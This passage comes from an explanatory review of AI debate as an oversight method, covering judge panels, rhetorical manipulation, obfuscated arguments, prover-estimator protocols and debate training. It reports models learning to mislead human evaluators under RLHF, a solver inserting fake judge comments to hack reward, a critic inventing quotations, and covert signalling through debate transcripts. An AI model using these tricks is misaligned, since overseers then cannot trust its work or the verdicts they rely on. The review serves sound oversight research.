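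Most of the improvement, though, came from the debate rather than the vote. In the larger sample mentioned earlier, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so the two kinds of voting seem to have added between one and four percentage points. With 72 groups, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Voting also did not reliably correct shared mistakes. With confidence weighting, panels were right 86.1% of the time when most members held the correct general belief, but 44.4% of the time when most held the mistaken one.

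Discussion helped even less. In one condition, small groups read a debate and then talked about it online for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, then fell to 62.2% after the discussion. For participants with the mistaken general belief, discussion left accuracy at 48% but raised average confidence from 63 to 68. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% before this discussion to 57.1% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

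These groups did not repeat the success of the groups that solved the card puzzle, where one person who saw the answer could show it to the others. Someone who correctly believes that a telescope has confirmed a new planet can't prove it in a chat room. Participants had also agreed not to look anything up, so they could only share their impressions.

Discussion can make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave two of them one of two general beliefs and the third the other. Requiring the panel to agree on a verdict reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels where the majority had the correct belief. In those panels, a simple vote after the debate would have been right 92.6% of the time, but the agreed verdict was right only 81.9% of the time.

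When judges had to reach agreement, those in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. When they were free to disagree, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%. In panels of seven copies that were free to disagree, minority judges were more likely to change their answer when it was right (16.5%) than when it was wrong (8.6%).

Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, which would challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also mention that the models may have more strictly followed instructions to hold a false belief than instructions to hold a true one. This second explanation seems at least as likely. The panels consisted only of judges given different instructions, so no liar had to defend a consistent story against an opponent.

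Discussion did help panels that mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic persona. With seven judges, these panels' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. In the mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong changed their answer 27.8% of the time, while those who were right did so only 11.1% of the time. The models and personas varied together, so we can't tell which mattered. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the protocols tested with both sizes.

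### Juries and trained debaters

Panels could matter more once debaters learn to exploit their judges. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the subjects on which a judge makes systematic errors. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several human judges oversee each debate, so a trick that works on one juror may fail on the others.

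How much a jury helps depends on whether the jurors have the same weaknesses. Suppose a judge is normally right 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time when a debater exploits their blind spot. A dishonest debater facing one judge will exploit it every time, so the judge is right 30% of the time. With three such jurors who all have different blind spots, the debater can exploit only one of them in any debate, and the majority is right 86% of the time. If all three have the same blind spot, the majority is right 22% of the time, which is worse than the single judge.

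Voudouris acknowledges that a jury can amplify error when its members share biases. Adding jurors won't remove a misconception that most people hold, so a developer would have to choose jurors with different biases. In the COVID-19 experiment, sceptical and mainstream judges were about equally accurate after a debate. This suggests that mixing the two groups would barely reduce the accuracy of individual jurors, and would make the jury as a whole more accurate if the groups tended to be wrong about different claims.

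The panel experiments so far cannot show how judges would cope with debaters who look for their shared misconceptions. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters fixed statements and told them nothing about the judges' beliefs, so the panels faced only the misconceptions that the questions happened to involve. A debater trained to persuade a panel would have a strong incentive to find a misconception that most of its members share.

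## Can rhetoric beat truth when the other side can reply?

In most of these experiments, debaters argued as well as they could, but nobody told them to exploit weaknesses in human reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one debater does. They had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The innocent suspect in each story was the one that readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears. One debater accused his mother, who had locked him up because she thought football was too dangerous. The other argued that the quarterback had staged his own disappearance.

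AI models wrote the debates. Each debater described the case, made an accusation and rebutted the other side. Both had the full story and were told not to invent facts. Liu and colleagues started with one plain debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles. Anchoring presents information early to keep later judgements close to it. Verbosity makes the case longer, and jargon makes it sound technical or legal without adding substance. The fourth style uses fallacies, such as treating two options as the only ones. They applied each style to the correct side and to the incorrect side, in two versions, which gave 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones.

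| Style | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is significant (*p* = 0.002). No single style had a significant effect, but at most 80 people judged each one. The differences between styles are well within what chance could produce, so we shouldn't use the table to rank them.

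A shift of 8.6 points in an otherwise even contest is about 0.35 in log-odds. In the toy model, an honest debater with a truth advantage of 1 would win 66% of the time against an opponent with this extra help, down from 73%. Debate would be less accurate, but honesty would still be the better strategy. In these stories, however, the correct side seems to have had almost no advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of 52%, so style may have mattered more than truth here only because truth had so little effect.

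The 22-point gap between the same two figures could come from an advantage to speaking first or from differences between the stories. The correct side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, and one pair may have been harder. Developers can guard against a possible order effect by showing each speaking order to half the judges.

### A reply that ignored the trick

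The opponents in this study could not respond to the manipulation. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, they kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent rebutted an argument that the judge hadn't seen. Nobody pointed out the fallacies or asked what the jargon meant. This made the comparison cleaner, but the study therefore measured how well judges resist unchallenged rhetoric. A live opponent might have done better. The verbose side also got an extra supporting reason, so some of its gain may have come from substance.

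The 8.6 points are also more than a typical attempt at such rhetoric would produce, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. They rewrote the other debates until those met the same test. This is still a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, because training also selects whatever sways the judge.

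The main analysis assumes that a style helps the correct side as much as the incorrect one. If that's true, the effects should roughly cancel out when a model debates a copy of itself and both copies use the same style. A style that helps the incorrect side more would be a greater danger to debate, but this analysis can't show whether any of the four styles does this.

After giving their verdicts, judges said which side they thought was biased. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. This fits the idea that a trick works less well once it is exposed, and an opponent in a debate would try to expose it. But the question came after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

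Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, while those who gave other reasons, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. In the quarterback story, the mother says that her son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but a judge can tell she is lying by noticing that his friends saw it in his locker. This difference in accuracy doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since careful readers may notice such clues anyway, and some stories may have had better clues than others.

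Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges explicit criteria, like the scoring rubrics used in competitive debates. A judge would assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They say that checklists have made decisions more consistent across courtroom judges. The proposal still needs testing in AI debates, for accuracy as well as consistency. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a person questioning a single model. The person accepts a claim only if it passes set checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Eloquence can't make up for a failed check, but the rule is only useful for claims that somebody knows how to check.

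### True statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran between people in late 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

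Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. They often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked this breakdown than when they also presented their own. The later rules therefore had both sides argue for their own answers at the same time, then object to each other's arguments.

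Those rules also narrowed the debate to one disputed claim per round, so an honest debater had nothing to dispute if every individual claim was true. Barnes and Christiano solved this in *Debate update* by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can then accept each statement and dispute what the statements imply together.

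Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the escaped air no longer displaces any water, so the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the dishonest debater could switch to whichever suited the step under attack. The honest debater struggled to explain this in the 250 characters allowed.

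Cross-examination is the proposed remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater for the opponent to question later. The copy has no information about which step the opponent is attacking, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that water spills over. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

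People can't be copied the way AI systems can, so the researchers had to approximate cross-examination. When a debater's answer surprised the opponent, they went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not report a success rate. It should help most against debaters who change their story. A debater with a consistent but one-sided story can give the same answers each time, so the opponent still has to supply what the story leaves out.

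### When the verdict is right but the judge is misled

Debaters usually have a good reason to supply evidence their opponents left out, because it can win them the debate. They have no such reason if the evidence doesn't affect the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is, but she chooses evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. If the real cause was a flood, Bob has no reason to say so, because he is arguing that the bridge is safe and discussing what damaged it would hurt his case. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but may wrongly blame the people who maintained it.

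In their model, a debater tries to maximise

**U = Φ + λΨ**

where Φ is success at the official task, such as winning the debate, Ψ is success at some hidden aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. If many strategies win equally often, the debater can choose the one that best serves Ψ at no cost.

Holland and colleagues apply the model to a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024). The protocol lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing. Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and random draws based on these probabilities determine the results. Bob can challenge any report, and the judge then checks that step. Alice secretly wants to reveal which of two hypotheses is true, so she shifts all her reports slightly up if one is true and slightly down if the other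 is.

They prove that if each shift is smaller than 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the computation favours her. Here *d* is at least 150 and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. Meanwhile, the information that the transcript gives away grows at least in proportion to

**Δ²*T***

until there is nothing left to reveal, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps. Halving the shift means that Alice needs four times as many steps to reveal the same amount.

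With *d* = 150, the permitted shifts are at most 0.04 percentage points. If every step would otherwise be a fair coin toss, someone who counted the results could guess the hypothesis correctly about 51% of the time after a thousand steps and about 80% of the time after a million. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about very long computations. A debate in ordinary language has far fewer steps but gives debaters much more freedom in each, and the model doesn't measure that freedom. The model also measures only what a judge could learn from the transcript, not whether judges would notice it or come to believe something false.

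To limit this kind of signalling, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last *W* steps, not just the error in one step. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a constant shift does not, so with 100 steps Bob can detect shifts a tenth as large. He needs at least 256 steps to detect the shifts that go unpunished under the first theorem. A debater whose shifts are large enough to detect then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim wins at least 60%. The judge has to check more steps, and the rule catches only a constant numerical shift, so it wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention.

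### Errors that neither side can find

Being able to reply doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the error in the opponent's argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether 8,633 is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice says that it is prime because no number from 2 to 46 divides it and no number from 47 to 92 does. Together those claims would prove her case, so one of them must be false. Bob soon finds that 8,633 is 89 × 97 and challenges the second claim. But if the number has 600 digits, he may have no practical way to find a factor. He can then only guess which claim to challenge, and if he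 guesses wrong, everything Alice says from then on is true.

Even with 8,633, if Bob guessed at random each time, he would reach the false statement about 89 in only about one in 91 debates. In the others, the judge would see Bob challenge a correct statement by Alice and would probably rule for her. This game looks like the prime-counting game from the 2018 paper, but in that game Bob always knew which half to challenge. The theorem behind it allowed him unlimited computing power.

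Bob could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano admit that the prime number example might not fool a judge, since testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every question they had studied, and the honest arguments were also long chains in which one error could ruin the conclusion. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to rule for the honest side.

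This evidence comes from informal trials by a small team, who found a weakness but did not measure how often it decides debates. Real cases are easy to think of, though. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to say where, and the programmer may not know either.

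Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single error, or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Letting Bob be uncertain

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem with a method in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the error.

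1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns an initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these new estimates imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points from him. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
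5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true and scores Bob's estimate against that decision.

Suppose Alice's argument needs four subclaims to be true and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 75% likely to be true. These estimates fit his view that the main claim is false, so Alice can't accuse him of inconsistency. If she bets that he has underestimated one of the subclaims, she gains 0.25 points if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Her average gain is

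**0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0**

In the earlier game, the same uncertainty would usually have lost Bob the debate.

A dishonest Bob can also use this defence against a sound argument. Suppose all four subclaims are true, and Bob again says that one of them must be false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only 25 points off on each subclaim. If each subclaim depends on four more, he can spread the doubt again and be only about 6 points off on each of those. After a few rounds, his errors are too small for Alice to gain much by exposing them.

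The honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't collapse when one part fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if

**chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × largest error in the probability of any subclaim**

so a smaller *ρ* means a sturdier argument. They give the example of a majority of studies. Suppose Alice claims that most of 12 studies found a drug effective, and eight of them did. To deny this, Bob has to claim that at least two of the eight are flawed. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he must be 25 points off on each, so *ρ* is 4. If Alice had instead given a proof with 12 necessary steps, Bob could deny it by being only about 8 points off on each step, and *ρ* would be 12. With ten times as many studies and the same two-thirds majority, *ρ* is still 4, but for a proof with ten times as many steps it is 120.

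The points at stake grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so when Alice finally exposes Bob, she gains more than she could have lost earlier. But raising *ρ* or adding rounds slows training, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for *ρ* = 4 and 250,000 for *ρ* = 12.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Alice does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. They assume that she knows a stable argument for the correct answer and can answer every subclaim in it. They also assume that Bob has access to the same knowledge and somewhat more computing power, that training reaches the right equilibrium, and that the judge's final decisions are correct. The proof allows Bob extra computing power that grows about eightfold with each additional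 subclaim per round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

If the only argument Alice knows is unstable, she loses even when she is right. Developers should usually prefer this kind of failure, because rejecting a correct answer is less dangerous than rewarding a false one. But in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes says that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples from 2020. The problem then was how to tell sound but unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. Barnes also suggests that the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. If so, stable arguments may be more common than those debates implied.

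AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, identifies other gaps. The proof that Bob has a good strategy uses an exponential-time procedure, so it shows that the strategy exists, not that training would find it. Evidence that looks independent may also share a source. If all eight favourable drug studies used the same faulty data, one error would invalidate them all, and Alice's apparently sturdy argument would be fragile. The protocol also drops the counterarguments that made the original game a debate, and AISI lists restoring them as an open problem.

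The protocol also doesn't protect against a judge's systematic errors, since Alice chooses which claim reaches the judge. When a reader asked what would happen if people always rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable, Irving agreed that such biases are "a big issue".

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a simpler protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case instead of only on average. But it covers the same class of sufficiently stable problems, so it doesn't help with fragile arguments.

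### Letting the debaters agree

Another remedy is to have the models collaborate instead of compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from human mediation. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives a verdict. If the models can't agree, the judge should at least have a narrower question to settle.

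The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly graduate level, on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its first answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last row shows how often the better model in each pair was right at the start.

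| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution led to more accurate verdicts than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. With debate, judges did about as well as if they had picked between the two answers at random, apparently because they were too weak to follow the arguments. In another test with different judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones.

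Debate looks less impressive next to simpler methods. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, judges did better when they read two independent cases. Averaged over both pairs, always trusting the better model would have been slightly more accurate than disagreement resolution, although a judge might not know which model was better.

The judges also had few disputes to settle, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreements it reviewed. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether two models can resolve their disagreements themselves, and it provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can settle a dispute once the debaters have narrowed it to a checkable point.

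In the published breakdown of each model's behavior, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer in 86% of the turns in which it had one, and a wrong answer in 87%, so it agreed with its partner almost regardless of who was right. Kimi K2 gave up correct answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48%, which may be why its pair did better.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and they warn of "agreement traps" in which both settle on a wrong answer. Two dishonest models that share an aim could agree on a falsehood, because no opponent gains by exposing them, and a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would approve their answer.

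## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Few of the models in these experiments had been trained to debate, so researchers were testing how the models already argued. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training is a harder test because any tactic that wins debates becomes more common.

Suppose a debater sometimes claims that experts have already checked its answer. It does this in 1% of its answers, and the judge accepts 80% of answers with the claim and 60% of those without it. In an experiment with 1,000 debates, this trick would change about two verdicts, and probably nobody would notice. Now suppose that each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to the reward it earns. After *n* rounds, the odds that the debater uses the trick are

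**(1/99) × (0.8/0.6)<sup>*n*</sup>**

The debater would use it half the time after 16 rounds and 99% of the time after 32. The formula gives the same result whether or not the trick has any connection with the truth. Being right should also earn more reward, but a debater can use the same trick on every question, while each hard problem needs its own solution. Judge hacking is a form of what researchers call "reward hacking", in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored instead of by doing the task.

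### Training without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. As an automatic substitute for human approval, the reward came from a model that predicted people's judgements for the questions, and from two simple tests for the programs. People then evaluated the models' work on 250 questions and 250 programming problems, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

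| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong work that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent about as long on the work as before and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they hadn't become careless. But the models had learned to fabricate more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting themselves. Their programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests people tend to write. One program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58% of the full set.

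The question-answering models chose which answer to defend, so they were in effect open consultants. Roger expected training to push such a consultant towards correct answers, but here it didn't. The models were capable of improving, since they became more accurate when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers. However, the models were small and the evaluators were hurried, which may have made it easier for the models to exploit the evaluators' mistakes than to learn to answer correctly.

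In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested whether having an opponent changes what a model learns. They used questions about stories that the judge could not read. A small Llama 3 model first imitated existing debates. It then practised against itself, writing two versions of a speech and learning to prefer the one that made the judge more confident in its side. The researchers trained a consultant, which argues without an opponent, in a similar way. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to match human verdicts.

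Training the debater raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. After the consultant was trained, the judge accepted its answer more often, up from 36% of the time to 50%, but became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what works on one particular judge.

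Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two opposing consultants who could not see each other's speeches, and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases, and at most a small part came from the debaters' replies. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, which is what a developer wants from training.

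### A solver and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), a team at Google DeepMind directly measured what happens when debaters are trained to win. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. Each debate had four steps.

1. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem.
2. Bob reads her solution and writes a critique.
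3. A weaker model reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team did not train. In the baseline, Alice had no critic and the judge read only her solution. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for being right. That run gives a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve.

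To detect hacking, the team measured how closely verdicts followed the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

**MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]**

The judge accepts *TP* correct and *FP* incorrect answers, and rejects *TN* incorrect and *FN* correct ones. An MCC of 1 means its verdicts are perfect, and 0 means they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge at first accepts 60 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Alice then learns a trick, and the judge accepts 72 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.92. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 77%, but the MCC falls from 0.54 to 0.26.

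Similarly, in the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the MCC declined steadily. She learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

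With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. This matters more than the height of the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training. Alice's peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

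**(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%**

of the gap. The percentage sounds more impressive than the gain of about 2 points it describes, and it depends on a ceiling from a single run. The team calculates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak but acknowledges that this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so we can't tell from them whether a slower baseline would also have taken longer to start hacking. But slower learning doesn't explain as naturally why Alice reached a higher peak with a critic, learning more mathematics before her progress stopped than she did without one.

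The experiment also supports the idea that tricks generalize more easily than skills. Reward from the judge carried over from the training problems to new ones better than reward for correct answers did. The team suggests that a judge may make much the same errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Human readers are also swayed by length, but the effect is worse in training. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, she gets almost no reward either way, so training does not favor correct answers.

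The team therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but did not limit Bob's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Any word limit may leave Bob without room to explain a subtle error. This matters less in mathematics, where a critic can often point to a single wrong step, than it would for an objection to the design of a medical trial.

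It would also be hard to choose a limit without an answer key, because a critic who wins 95% of debates may be hacking the judge or facing a solver who is nearly always wrong.

Even with a limit, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training, although his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and he had often done so early on. A prompt that told him to attack produced the same behaviour. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Training to win evidently removes much of a critic's willingness to agree. Elasky and colleagues had found that debate helped when a critic was better than the judge at recognising correct work, but their critics had not been trained to win.

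In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say this need not matter, and compare Bob to a defence attorney who must argue the case whatever the facts. As in the 2018 game, only Alice's first answer matters after training, so Bob may lie as long as she becomes more accurate. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a training method, but it means a successful training run doesn't make the verdicts trustworthy. Bob's behaviour also disappointed the researchers, since he used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against Alice.

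### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Its verdicts matched the truth most closely when it saw both Bob's critique and Alice's rebuttal, less closely with only the critique, and least closely with neither. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

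The rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge, as in the experiments where judges learned all they needed from one critique. A right of reply may therefore be most valuable when the judge can't check the critique. Alice's rebuttals were flawed, since she also wrote in capitals and accused Bob of misconduct, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when both sides had spoken.

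In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak. In one early solution, she revealed this instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending an error. The team calls this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

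In the least encouraging test, the team used the correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing Alice. He improved only slowly. When the team instead rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to tell correct ones from incorrect ones fairly well. So a critic can know the truth and still struggle to convey it. Bob may have struggled because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too slow to change its mind. In the toy model's terms, the truth advantage with this judge may have been small.

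### Better answers from worse verdicts

Judge hacking and accuracy can also rise together. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In longer debates, that critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

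A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to mislead the judge, those rates fall to 40% and 10%. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%. But correct solutions are still 30 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, so the solver has the same incentive to be correct. Training fails when the two acceptance rates converge, which must happen if the critic wins every time, because both rates are then zero.

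Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questions whether developers need to train the critic at all. Its post *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) used selection as a cheap stand-in for training. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the highest-scoring of *n* randomly drawn solutions. The solution ranked *k*th from the bottom among 50 gets chosen with probability

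**(*k*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>**

With *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw. The critic could choose among its critiques the same way, aiming for the lowest score.

On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Choosing the critic's best critiques made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly because averaging them gives a steadier score, and that picking the most damaging one adds little.

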